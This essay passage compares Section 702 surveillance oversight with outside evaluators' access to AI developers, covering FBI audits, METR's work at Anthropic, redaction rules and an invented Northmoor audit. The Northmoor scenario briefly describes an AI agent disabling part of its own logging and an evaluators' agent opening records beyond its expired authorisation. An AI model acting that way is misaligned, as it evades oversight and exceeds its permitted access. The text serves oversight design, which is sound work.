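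Only agency staff and the Justice Department follow the programme from week to week. Until 2023 the department reviewed samples, usually 90 days of searches from one FBI field office. It prioritised big offices, so it audited some small ones only every four years, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board staff. Now the department and the FBI's auditors read every recorded search for an American, using logs that show the search term, the date, the analyst and the written reason.

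FBI employees who break the rules can also be penalized. Under procedures the bureau adopted in June 2023, anyone suspected of deliberate or reckless misuse loses access at once, pending an investigation. Negligent errors count against an employee for 24 months and lead to retraining, a session with government lawyers and, if they continue, reassignment to a different job. Compliance affects office leaders' bonuses and chances of promotion. The Justice Department's inspector general thought the procedures had probably improved compliance but couldn't say by how much.

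### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The FBI set up its Office of Internal Auditing in 2020, on the Attorney General's instructions. Director Kash Patel disbanded it in May 2025. Eddington (2026), in *FISA Reauthorization Fearmongering and Disinformation Kicks Into Overdrive*, credits the office with uncovering 278,000 improper searches and calls its closure part of a systematic destruction of oversight. Eddington writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The oversight board's staff, however, say the office was relocated, and that the same seven auditors do the same work inside the FBI's Inspection Division.

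Both accounts can be true. The 7,413 search terms used in 2025 come to about 20 a week for each auditor, which looks manageable, though one term may involve several searches. But the office has lost its separate standing and its head, and the auditors now belong to the division that investigates agents for misconduct. That may give their findings more force, but it may also make agents less willing to explain an honest mistake to them.

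Dismissals have weakened the oversight board more. It has five seats and needs three members to conduct oversight business, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). On 27 January 2025 President Trump dismissed all three Democrats, leaving one Republican, Beth Williams. A federal court ruled the dismissals unlawful and ordered the government to reinstate the members, but it appealed. In April 2026 the appeals court was still waiting for the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, another case about the president's power to dismiss members of independent agencies.

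The board had also lacked a quorum during the 2017 debate over renewing Section 702. POGO's *Key Government Privacy Watchdog Muzzled During Surveillance Debate* notes that it couldn't hire staff either, because only its chair may do so and the chair had resigned. A watchdog that depends on presidential appointments can be unable to function when Congress wants its advice.

Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general across the government in January 2025, but not the Justice Department's, whose office later finished its review of the FBI's searches. The 2024 renewal of Section 702 had required the FBI to help both the inspector general and Congress do more oversight, according to the Congressional Research Service.

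That law also gave 12 congressional leaders and senior committee members the right to attend FISA Court proceedings, or to send up to two staff members each. The Justice Department's procedures for these visits forbid note-taking, limit what observers may discuss with colleagues, and exclude them when "protected information" comes up. The first two restrictions leave observers of little use to a committee. The chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee and its senior Democrat complained about the procedures in a joint letter in November 2025.

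Outsiders have little way to judge how well the committees do their job. In March 2026 a judge gave the FBI until 10 April to process 28 pages about breaches of Section 702, including its correspondence with Congress. Eddington's *Trump DOJ Continues To Withhold FISA Section 702 Noncompliance Records* (2026) reports that the government sent 14 heavily redacted pages three days late and withheld the rest. The House was due to vote on renewal two days later.

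### The board's divided report of 2023

The board last reviewed Section 702 with a full membership in September 2023. All five members agreed that the programme was valuable and that Congress should renew it, but they split three to two over searches for Americans.

The three Democrats considered these searches one of the programme's most serious threats to privacy. They also doubted the searches' value, because the government had offered little to justify the nearly five million the FBI ran from 2019 to 2022. They wanted the FISA Court to approve a search before staff read what it returned, with exceptions for emergencies and for people who consent. Williams and her fellow Republican, Richard DiZinno, thought the majority had overstated the risks and undervalued the searches. They expected a court requirement to stop most of the useful searches, and preferred to reform the FBI from within.

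Later events partly supported each side. The FBI cut its searches for information about Americans by about 87% between 2023 and 2025, which suggests that the majority was right to doubt the value of many of them. But it made the cut through internal approval and training, as the minority had wanted, without going to a judge.

In their April 2026 report, the board's staff describe the opposite problem. They fear that paperwork, "audit fatigue" and the threat of discipline now deter FBI staff from searches they ought to run. The board's staff could publish without a quorum because the board had approved the project in December 2024, before the dismissals. Eddington dismisses the report as a solo publication by Williams, and quotes Senator Wyden's complaint that it omits a secret interpretation of Section 702 that the 2023 report's classified annex had covered. The report's figures are useful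 whoever published them, but its conclusions deserve less weight than those of 2023 because nobody who disagreed could vote or attach a dissent.

### Why self-reporting misses some errors

The FBI tool described in the previous section, which let agents pick an American from a list of a target's contacts, had been in one of the bureau's main systems since 2014. Two sets of auditors missed it because the logs they reviewed contained only the agent's first search. Justice Department reviewers first questioned it in August 2024, during a field office review. The FBI has since switched the tool back on, after changing it to record every use and prompt the agent for a reason.

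An agent needed a lawyer's approval to search for the Ohio professor but not for the ministry adviser, a foreigner. An agent who retrieved the adviser's messages and then selected the professor had avoided the approval step that protected her, even if every message was already on the screen. The board's staff consider the past privacy risk minimal, since the tool nearly always showed part of what the agent had already retrieved, but that argument leaves out the missed approval.

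More auditors don't solve this if they all read the same log. Suppose two audits each catch 90% of the improper searches they examine, independently of each other. Together they catch

1 − 0.1² = 99%.

If a tenth of improper searches never reach the log, the share falls to

0.9 × 0.99 ≈ 89%,

and a third audit would raise it only to about 90%. A single visit to see how agents actually use the software could find more.

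Self-reporting works well when a rule is clear and breaking it leaves a record, as when an agent searches without approval or an analyst removes a target late. It is poor at catching failures that leave no record, such as the deletion program that stopped working, and acts that nobody has classified as covered by the rules.

Auditors who judge one search at a time may also miss a change in the overall pattern. The FBI's "sensitive" searches, which involve politicians, journalists, religious groups and the like, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. Even if every search was justified and properly approved, someone should still ask why the number nearly quadrupled. Wyden says the FBI refused to explain the increase.

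Quicker detection would help, but in May 2025 ODNI concluded that the FBI lacked the resources to introduce near-real-time monitoring within a year.

### Checking evaluators and developers

An auditor of access to an AI company's internals has to watch both the evaluators and the developer. Evaluators may read things outside their certified categories. Developers may steer evaluators towards harmless material, or withhold the time, records and computing power they need. A log of what evaluators opened helps only with the first problem. To detect the second, the log must also include what evaluators asked for, what the developer refused, and how long the developer took to deliver the rest.

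Who the evaluators are matters as well. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from a group of twelve research organisations, sets five conditions:

- No frontier company owns or governs the evaluator, has other significant business with it, or pays it according to its findings.
- Each company admits several evaluation organisations and lets them say where they disagree, with each other or with its staff.
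- Evaluators disclose their methods, access and terms, and can speak to the company's board without a filter.
- The company doesn't retaliate over unflattering findings, and the evaluators' funding survives them.
- Evaluators get the access of highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff, except where customers' and other outsiders' data needs protection.

More than 100 people signed the letter, including leaders and staff of several organisations that do this work. The conditions therefore reflect some expertise and also some self-interest.

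Not all existing deals meet them. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and that in the same announcement Anthropic called pooled or government funding a better arrangement. Accenture also sells services built on Anthropic's models, under a partnership dating from December 2025, which seems to conflict with the ban on other significant business. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. That rule is easy to check, but it doesn't cover a commercial partner that owns no shares.

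*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticizes the Forum's more detailed standard, AEF-1. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. It is lenient about friends and family, and donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman's earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), traces the ties of the Forum's members to the industry and to one another. For instance, one METR board member was also a founding adviser at Transluce.

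Some of these ties are unavoidable in so small a field, because most people who understand frontier models have worked for or alongside the companies that build them. But most of the gaps would be easy to close. Brundage and colleagues call for cooling-off periods before an evaluator assesses a former employer and before she joins a company she has assessed. Each might last a year. A job offer during an assessment needs its own rule, because it may influence her report before she resigns. She should declare the offer the same day and step aside unless she turns it down. Apollo Research already excludes staff with a financial interest in the company under evaluation, though that rule may not cover a job offer or a friendship.

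Rotation keeps evaluators from becoming too familiar, but it also removes people just as they learn the systems. A team of six could replace two members every six months, so that each member would serve 18 months and four of the six would always have at least six months' experience. Rotating whole organisations would be better, but there are not yet enough of them.

Bak-Coleman's strongest point is that a developer can use future invitations to influence present findings. A declaration of interests cannot prevent this, so someone other than the developer has to choose the evaluators. Brundage and colleagues want rules that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of listed American companies. The new body would be a non-profit with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an evaluator's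 accreditation. If it also assigned evaluators to developers, an evaluator could publish a harsh report without risking its next job.

### Whether METR can check Anthropic

Gyges published the harshest criticism of the present arrangement on 16 September 2026, a month before METR's team moved in. Gyges's most serious objection is that METR lacks independence. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would have to withdraw from an audit.

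METR takes no cash from AI companies for its work but accepts free use of their models, which could be worth millions of dollars. It also received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, which had been funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges suspects that RAND and its funder always meant the money for METR, but concedes there is no proof.

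METR is also small, with about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also remove METR at will, although Gyges ranks this last.

The best reply is that METR can be useful without being a regulator. METR said in an older statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that it had never meant to claim to audit anything or provide meaningful oversight. Amodei made the comparison with bank supervisors. METR can supply information from inside the company, and readers can judge that partly by what it has published since.

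METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic. In November it said publicly that Anthropic's models might already have crossed a warning threshold, and its companion study disclosed how much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted. The terms of METR's work have also improved. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of an October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, though it removed nothing. For the November work, Anthropic could only redact material, and METR could tell readers when its findings depended on what had been redacted.

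A small team can evaluate a much larger company by sampling and staging tests, as seven FBI auditors do for a bureau of tens of thousands. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face wants evaluators to have expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. An organisation with no ties to Anthropic can rerun a repeatable test.

This reply rebuts the charge that METR's presence is worthless, but it doesn't show that METR can stop anything. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risks were low, so their disagreement had little effect on the company. Nobody yet knows what either would do if METR found a reason to delay a profitable model. Gyges was right to object to the comparison with bank supervisors, and the sensible response is to add evaluators with different funders and give at least one of them a legal right to stay.

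### Where a serious finding goes

An evaluator who finds something dangerous and gets no response needs another place to report it. Charnock and colleagues describe four options for escalating concerns: no formal procedure, a senior employee responsible for safety, an independent oversight body such as the board, or a government agency. They want a named executive to be accountable for the company's response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to a body like OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose some of Anthropic's directors. The developer would publish which recommendations it accepts and report on its progress. Later, as assessments mature, government would handle particularly serious concerns that other mechanisms have failed to resolve.

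A company's board can stop a project the same day, but unlike a government agency, it shares the company's interest in releasing products. Under Section 702, the Justice Department can bring an agency's breach before a court that can end the practice. American evaluators have no equivalent, because no federal agency has a clear legal duty to receive their warnings or power to act on them. In Europe, the European Commission could at least open its own evaluation.

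Deadlines would keep the executive or the board from delaying a concern indefinitely. The executive might have five working days to respond and the board ten more, after which the evaluators could notify the government without asking permission. If they thought serious harm was imminent, they would notify all three at once. The contract would have to permit these notifications in advance, since an evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement shouldn't have to consult a lawyer during an emergency.

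### The quarterly audit at Northmoor

In October 2027 an auditor examines the July to September access log at Northmoor, an invented developer. The approver ruled on the evaluators' requests and keeps the full logs, so it would be checking its own work if it did the audit. The accrediting body therefore assigns the audit to a different firm, which makes four comparisons.

| The auditor takes | And compares it with | Result |
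|---|---|---|
| Every record the evaluators opened | The requests in force at that moment | 21,346 of 21,400 openings match |
| Every approved request | What Northmoor delivered, and when | Northmoor fulfilled all 38, but eight took about nine working days and the rest about two |
| The files delivered | The copies Northmoor preserved when each request arrived | No differences except the removals the approver had allowed |
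| The access log | The storage servers' own record of what they sent | The log lacks 2,900 excerpts |

The evaluators' AI agent made 41 of the 54 openings that match no request. Its request had expired at 6 p.m., but its account stayed open until midnight. An evaluator made the other 13 when she followed a link from a discussion of an alert into the plans for Northmoor's unreleased product. She closed them after four minutes and told nobody. The auditor reports both sets of openings as breaches. The agent's account now expires with its request, and the lead evaluator takes the colleague who opened the plans off work that involves the product.

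All eight slow requests concerned Northmoor's training computers. The company's own risk staff had typically received the same access within a day. The evaluators had never complained, because no single delay seemed worth a dispute. Northmoor's safety executive explains that only one engineer is allowed to supervise visitors to those machines, which may well be the whole reason for the delays. The auditor doesn't need to settle the motive, since the delays weaken the assessment either way. When the executive proposes no remedy within five working days, the lead evaluator takes the matter to the board's safety committee, which arranges for three more engineers to be trained as supervisors.

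The missing excerpts come from the page where evaluators search staff discussions of alerts. The page shows the first lines of every match, but the software logs a message only when someone opens it in full. Nearly all the excerpts came from searches made under a valid request. Forty came from one search for an engineer's surname, by an evaluator trying to find a conversation he half remembered. Under the rules, that is a search for a person, and he had recorded no reason for it.

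## What the public is told

Most checks on Section 702 produce a secret report to a court or a congressional committee. The public learns of a breach only when the government releases a document or someone leaks it. Outside evaluators who work inside AI companies write for the public, but the company they examine usually has some control over what they can publish.

### The duty to release court opinions

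In 2013 Edward Snowden, who worked for an NSA contractor, revealed that the FISA Court had secretly interpreted the law to allow the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Congress responded in 2015 with the USA FREEDOM Act, which requires the Director of National Intelligence to review every FISA Court opinion that contains a significant interpretation of the law and publish as much of it as practicable. Officials may black out passages. They may also withhold a whole opinion to protect national security or secret sources and methods, but then they must publish a summary of how the court interpreted the law.

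The Act originally set no deadline for publishing opinions, and the delays varied widely. Judge Collyer's 2017 opinion on the NSA's forbidden searches came out about two weeks after she signed it. Judge Boasberg's 2018 opinion took almost a year to come out, and the opinion on the 2021 certifications took about 13 months. In 2024 Congress added a limit of 180 days from the start of a review.

The 2015 Act also required yearly statistics, which ODNI had first published voluntarily in 2014. These reports count court orders, targets and searches for Americans, though the law at first excused the FBI from counting its searches. In 2022 ODNI published an FBI total of about 3.4 million searches, which showed Congress the scale of a problem that court opinions had described mostly through examples.

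Readers need the court's opinions to interpret the statistics. Its March 2025 opinion, for instance, showed that the FBI's totals could leave out searches made with the bureau's filtering tool.

### The opinion of 17 March 2026

In the opinion approving the current certification, the court reportedly objected to similar tools at several agencies. The Justice Department gave Congress the opinion in April, but it was classified, so members who had read it could not quote it in public. EPIC says the opinion describes "major compliance problems", a phrase EPIC itself puts in quotation marks.

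On 30 April, hours before Section 702 was due to expire, Senator Wyden agreed to support a 45-day extension. In return, the Republican and Democratic leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee joined him in a letter to the Justice Department and ODNI, according to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal*. The senators wrote that the legally required review was already under way and that they expected the officials to finish it and release the opinion within 15 days, to inform the debate on renewal.

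That would have left about four weeks for debate before the new deadline of 12 June. But an expectation in a letter has no legal force, and the officials didn't meet it. The opinion was still secret on 29 October, when Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accused the administration of breaking the law to hide its misconduct.

The dates support his claim about the deadline. If the review had begun by 30 April, as the senators' letter indicates, the 180 days ran out on 27 October at the latest. The officials could still be within the law if they formally waived release, but they would then have to give the public a summary. It is harder to judge from outside whether they are hiding misconduct, since the delay is shorter than several that came before the limit existed.

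In October EPIC asked ODNI for the opinion under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. ODNI didn't respond, and on 24 November EPIC sued it in the federal district court in Washington. The judge can read the document privately and order ODNI to release any part that the Act doesn't exempt. But judges tend to defer to intelligence agencies about what has to stay secret, and these cases often take more than a year. The certification expires in March 2027, so even if EPIC wins, the authorisation may have ended by the time it receives the opinion.

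### What secrecy protects, and what it did to the vote

Officials usually defend secrecy by arguing that foreign targets read American court opinions. A target who learned how the NSA sorts intercepted messages might change how he communicates. That is a good reason to withhold technical details but a weak reason to withhold an entire opinion about search tools, because the government published the March 2025 opinion, including its description of the FBI's tool. The NSA's and CIA's tools may be more sensitive, but officials could black out the passages describing them and release the court's legal reasoning.

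Secrecy also makes it harder for Congress to write the law well. It led Congress to adopt a very broad definition of a communications provider in 2024, and something similar could happen with searches. Some reformers want a legal definition of a search that covers filtering tools, but lawyers outside government can't check a draft against the tools the court objected to.

In April, secrecy helped the programme's supporters. A single senator's objection can delay a bill for days, and by promising to release the opinion they won Wyden's cooperation and six more weeks for the programme. By June, secrecy had probably become a handicap. Supporters were asking for another extension without having released the opinion, so they had no published text with which to answer Wyden's warnings about a "secret interpretation" of the law. Secrecy was at most a contributing cause of the lapse, though, because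 the programme had already lost a lot of support over the Pulte dispute and the refusal to allow votes on reforms.

The officials who wanted Congress to renew the programme also controlled the release of the most relevant document about it. EPIC points out that the surveillance now continues under the FISA Court's order alone. So Congress is considering whether to restore the law while the public can't read the court's current account of how agencies have followed it.

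### Who may edit an evaluator's report

Anthropic gave up any veto over what the METR team in its offices publishes, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customers' data, communications with its lawyers and details of its models' architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

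OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research has no such list. Apollo will publish two reports, one on what training rewards and one on tests, internal use and whether monitors would detect subversion. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may request the redaction of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It will also list the questions it couldn't assess.

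A stricter rule applies to what OpenAI's staff tell Apollo, which Apollo can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This helps keep Apollo from publishing gossip as fact. It also gives OpenAI a partial veto over the kind of evidence that documents are least likely to contain, such as an engineer's account of a warning that nobody wrote down. As a safeguard, Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its findings.

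The report on the investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face breach is an example of a fairly open report. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the investigation for METR, discusses it in a personal essay (Cotra 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). METR published an appendix on its methods but did not publish its prompts or code. Cotra attributes such gaps to limited capacity and the need to work around redactions of intellectual property. Even so, she thinks a careful reader of the report can interpret the evidence about as well as she can.

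The terms have varied a good deal within a single year.

| Report in 2026 | What the developer may remove | What the evaluator may tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR on four developers, spring | Non-public information that the company hasn't approved for release | Whether redacted information was important to the conclusions |
| METR on misalignment at Anthropic, October | Anything, with a veto over the whole review | That Anthropic had these rights and removed nothing |
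| METR on the pace of research at Anthropic, November | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended significantly on it |
| METR's team inside Anthropic, terms announced in October | Information in set categories | Whether each redaction seems justified |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, forthcoming | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions, and refusals to confirm what staff said, limit the conclusions |

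Anthropic had a broader right to redact in the November assessment than under the terms it had announced three weeks earlier. METR had started the assessment in August, which may explain the difference.

### METR's assessment of November 2026

METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic provided its models free for the work.

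Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main published measurement is a combined score from many benchmarks, which had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025. The result depends heavily on the method, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

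The low end of that range would mean that hardly anything had changed, and the high end would mean that Anthropic was making almost three years' progress in one year. To choose between them, METR also used evidence that readers can't see. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. The redacted material includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing secrets.

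*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes METR as writing that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. Readers have to allow for this, because an evaluator that fears losing access might complain too mildly.

Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the company's co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is stronger here than it would be for most safety findings. Evidence of why a company's research has become faster also shows rivals how to speed up their own, and a rival that did so would add to the risk METR was studying. Publishing a flaw in a monitoring system, by contrast, could help other companies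 fix it in their own systems.

A public document can also mislead even when nothing is redacted. In August, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public sentence was defensible, but according to Brinsa, METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

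A redaction rule would not have covered a check that was never completed. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. The public knows about it because METR disclosed it.

Cotra argues that outsiders will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but shouldn't have to trust their judgment on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence, other companies can copy safety practices that work, scientists with no stake in the industry can join the debate, and everyone can see which evaluators are good. The last benefit is the hardest to replace, because someone who reads only "the risk is low" can't tell whether the evaluator was thorough or just friendly to the company.

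### Three rules for disclosure

A developer and its evaluators could agree on a closed list of grounds for redaction, and the developer would have to name the ground each time. The Freedom of Information Act works this way, with nine exemptions. A list prevents a developer from removing a finding merely because it is embarrassing, but only if the grounds are worded narrowly. "Customers' data" is easy to apply, but "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers" could cover most of what an evaluator learns about training. Even under Anthropic's narrower categories, most of the November evidence might still have been redacted if those categories include training methods as well as architecture.

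A list of redactions also doesn't cover information that the developer never put in the document. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 report contained no specific redactions, but the review drew on non-public evidence that the report's readers didn't have.

Evaluators could also state, in a sentence, whether the missing information matters to each conclusion. In its spring report on four developers, METR wrote that, except where it noted otherwise, no further redacted information had been important to its conclusions. Readers know they can stop worrying about the gaps in that report but should be careful with the November assessment. But METR's statement doesn't show whether the hidden evidence is convincing, and it comes from an organisation whose judgment is in question.

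Only someone who reads the full text can judge whether a redaction is justified. METR has done this for Anthropic's own reports. In March 2026, it reviewed the company's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, with access to five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). When Anthropic redacts METR's own report, however, METR is a party to the dispute, so someone else has to read the full text.

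Anthropic gave one of its own models access to internal documents, staff messages and code, and asked it whether the company's draft risk report omitted or over-redacted anything, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The model finished in 24 minutes, and its review opened with a disclosure that it had a conflict of interest. This may be a good way to catch careless omissions before publication, but it gives outsiders little reassurance, because Anthropic trained the model, chose what it could see and decided what to do with its answer.

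A neutral reader must have enough technical knowledge to recognise a real secret and no stake in the result. Such people are scarce, and each one is another person who might leak. But the reader's work can be brief, since only disputed passages and the evidence behind them need close attention. It makes sense to use all three rules together because the closed list settles the easy disputes, the evaluators' statement shows which remaining disputes matter, and the reader can concentrate on those.

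All three also need a deadline. On 5 November, METR published its view that the models Anthropic had on 15 July, 113 days earlier, might already have crossed a warning threshold. By then the company had newer models. The 2026 vote on Section 702 is a reason to tie publication to renewal, so that the people deciding whether to continue an arrangement can first read how it has gone.

### Northmoor's adverse finding

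The evaluators at the fictional developer Northmoor must publish a yearly report by 15 November 2027, about two weeks before the last day to file for renewal. They send Northmoor a draft on 18 October, and the company has ten working days to request redactions.

One embarrassing finding is that over two months, engineers closed 78 of 1,300 alerts, or 6%, without opening the session that the monitor had flagged. One of these was the alert from the afternoon of the product demonstration, about an agent that had switched off part of its own logging. According to the next paragraph, the agent used a setting that Northmoor hasn't yet locked and that 70% of the company's agents could change.

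Northmoor asks the evaluators to remove the 6% figure, the reference to the demonstration and the paragraph about the setting. The certification allows redactions for customers' identities, communications with lawyers, unrepaired security flaws, details of unreleased products and technical methods that would help a competitor. The 6% figure fits none of these, so it stays. The draft already leaves out the product's name, features and launch date, so the mention of a demonstration stays too. The paragraph about the setting describes an unrepaired flaw, so Northmoor may remove it.

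With only the closed list, the public would read about one agent and one hurried engineer. The evaluators therefore state that Northmoor has removed a paragraph about a security flaw, and that the paragraph affects how serious the finding is. Readers now know that something important is missing, but they can't tell whether two agents could have done the same thing or nearly all of them.

The accrediting body appoints a neutral reader, a security engineer who has never worked for Northmoor, the evaluators, the approver or the auditor. She takes two days to read the full report and the evidence behind this finding. She decides that an attacker could use the setting's name and location but would gain nothing from knowing that 70% of the agents could change it. She restores that figure and withholds two sentences until Northmoor has fixed the flaw.

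She also finds that the evaluators unfairly left out a fact in Northmoor's favor. They knew that engineers had gone back to 31 of the 78 sessions within a week and examined them properly. The published report gives both numbers. Northmoor locks the setting on 20 December, and the evaluators add the two missing sentences the next day.

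## Other systems of standing inspection and the objections to this one

Nobody appears to have proposed Section 702 as a model for evaluators' access to AI companies. The closest proposals apply single parts of its oversight to AI that the government itself uses. Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* looks to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, because people affected by secret government systems rarely get notice or an effective remedy in court. The board lost its quorum in January 2025, which makes it a less attractive model. Just Security's *The Double Black Box* lists FISA's annual reports to Congress as a possible model for reporting on national-security AI.

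Others address AI's effect on surveillance. In *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, Patel (2026) argues that using language models for surveillance erodes the rules that protect Americans. In *The Government Surveillance Reform Act*, the Foundation for American Innovation presents reform of Section 702 as a way to keep AI from concentrating power. The FISA Court at first refused the drug certification in 2025, so the Foundation's claim that the court has never rejected a certification outright is true only if that one is left out.

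### Four differences between surveillance and evaluation

The 1978 procedure has judges approve targets one at a time because a person can do little to resist the state. An AI developer is usually stronger than its evaluators, and requiring its permission for each examination would let it block any of them. This strengthens the case for standing authorisation, provided the evaluators are private.

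The case is weaker for a government agency. An NSA-led group has been developing the framework for American developers to give the government early access to their models. According to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the process seemed to run for its first eight weeks with no published criteria or timelines and no legal basis beyond government pressure. In the same period, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days. An agency with that much power over a company needs restraints like those on surveillance agencies.

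The intrusion also affects different people. Under Section 702 it falls on targets and people who happen to write to them, none of whom agreed to it. In an AI company it falls mainly on the company, which chose a risky business and profits from it, and this again favours a standing permission. But customers and staff are in the logs too, and their position is much like that of the Ohio professor. For them the comparison with surveillance holds, which is a reason not to let evaluators select records by name under a general approval.

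A foreign official can't object to the NSA collecting his email because he doesn't know about it. A developer knows which categories the approver has certified and can appeal, which makes a broad permission fairer. But this knowledge also gives the developer time to tidy up before evaluators look. Standing authorisation makes that harder, because a company that has agreed to a category for a year knows only that evaluators may open any covered session at any time. If it agreed to each visit separately, it would always know when they were coming and what they wanted.

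The difference between intercepted messages and AI models mostly weakens the case for yearly permissions on only one point, the risk of leaks. Leaked messages hurt the people in them and may alert a target, but a leaked model can be copied without limit, and nobody can recall the copies. Charnock and colleagues warn that an attacker with an evaluator's access might steal a model's weights, remove its safety controls or insert a backdoor (a hidden way to control it). A year-long permission keeps accounts in use for longer than a three-week visit does.

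How much this matters depends on who already has the same access. Suppose 1,000 of a developer's employees can read its agents' logs, and six evaluators join them. If every account is equally risky, the added exposure is

6 / 1,000 = 0.6%.

If only 20 employees can copy the weights, giving six evaluators the same ability adds

6 / 20 = 30%.

A standing permission is therefore easy to defend for logs and monitoring systems but hard for any access that would let evaluators copy the weights. Evaluators can still study activations on the developer's servers without taking a copy.

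### Inspectors with a desk on site

Several other systems give outsiders a standing right to inspect, and investigators have described at least one failure of each in detail.

| System | Legal basis | Who may enter | What they may see | Documented failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 702 | A federal statute and yearly certifications | Nobody; companies hand over messages | Messages to and from targets | The NSA collected domestic messages for years before the FISA Court knew |
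| Resident nuclear inspectors | Atomic Energy Act and 10 C.F.R. § 50.70 | Federal inspectors assigned to the plant | Records, premises and activities | Davis-Besse, 2002 |
| Resident bank examiners | 12 U.S.C. § 481 | Federal examiners | All the bank's affairs | JPMorgan Chase, 2012 |
| International nuclear safeguards | Non-Proliferation Treaty and an agreement with each state | Inspectors whom the state has accepted | Agreed points in declared facilities, and more under a later protocol | Iraq, before 1991 |
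| UK bulk warrants | Investigatory Powers Act 2016 | Nobody; the agencies intercept or obtain data | Bulk data, for listed purposes | MI5, 2014 to 2019 |

American nuclear law already requires something very close to what AI companies promised in September 2026. A plant must give resident inspectors the same immediate access as its regular employees, subject to identity checks and the rules on security and radiation. It must also give them a free office, and its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has generally kept at least two inspectors at each plant and reassigned them within seven years so that they don't grow too close to the operator.

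In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a lining less than half an inch thick still held the pressure. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2004 that Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors had known of signs such as boric acid deposits but hadn't recognised what they meant. In late 2001 the commission's staff had drafted an order to shut the plant for an inspection, but then let it run until February. The commission's inspector general found that a wish to spare the owner expense had influenced that decision. In 2006 the operating company admitted that employees had knowingly misled the commission about the reactor's condition.

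Bank examiners have even wider formal powers, since they may look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. About 65 of them worked inside JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in its London office lost more than $6 billion. A Senate investigation found that the trading unit had broken its risk limits more than 330 times in four months. In January the unit had adopted a new formula that cut its measured risk by half overnight. The bank had mentioned the new formula and breaches of the risk limits in its routine reports to the examiners, but nobody followed up.

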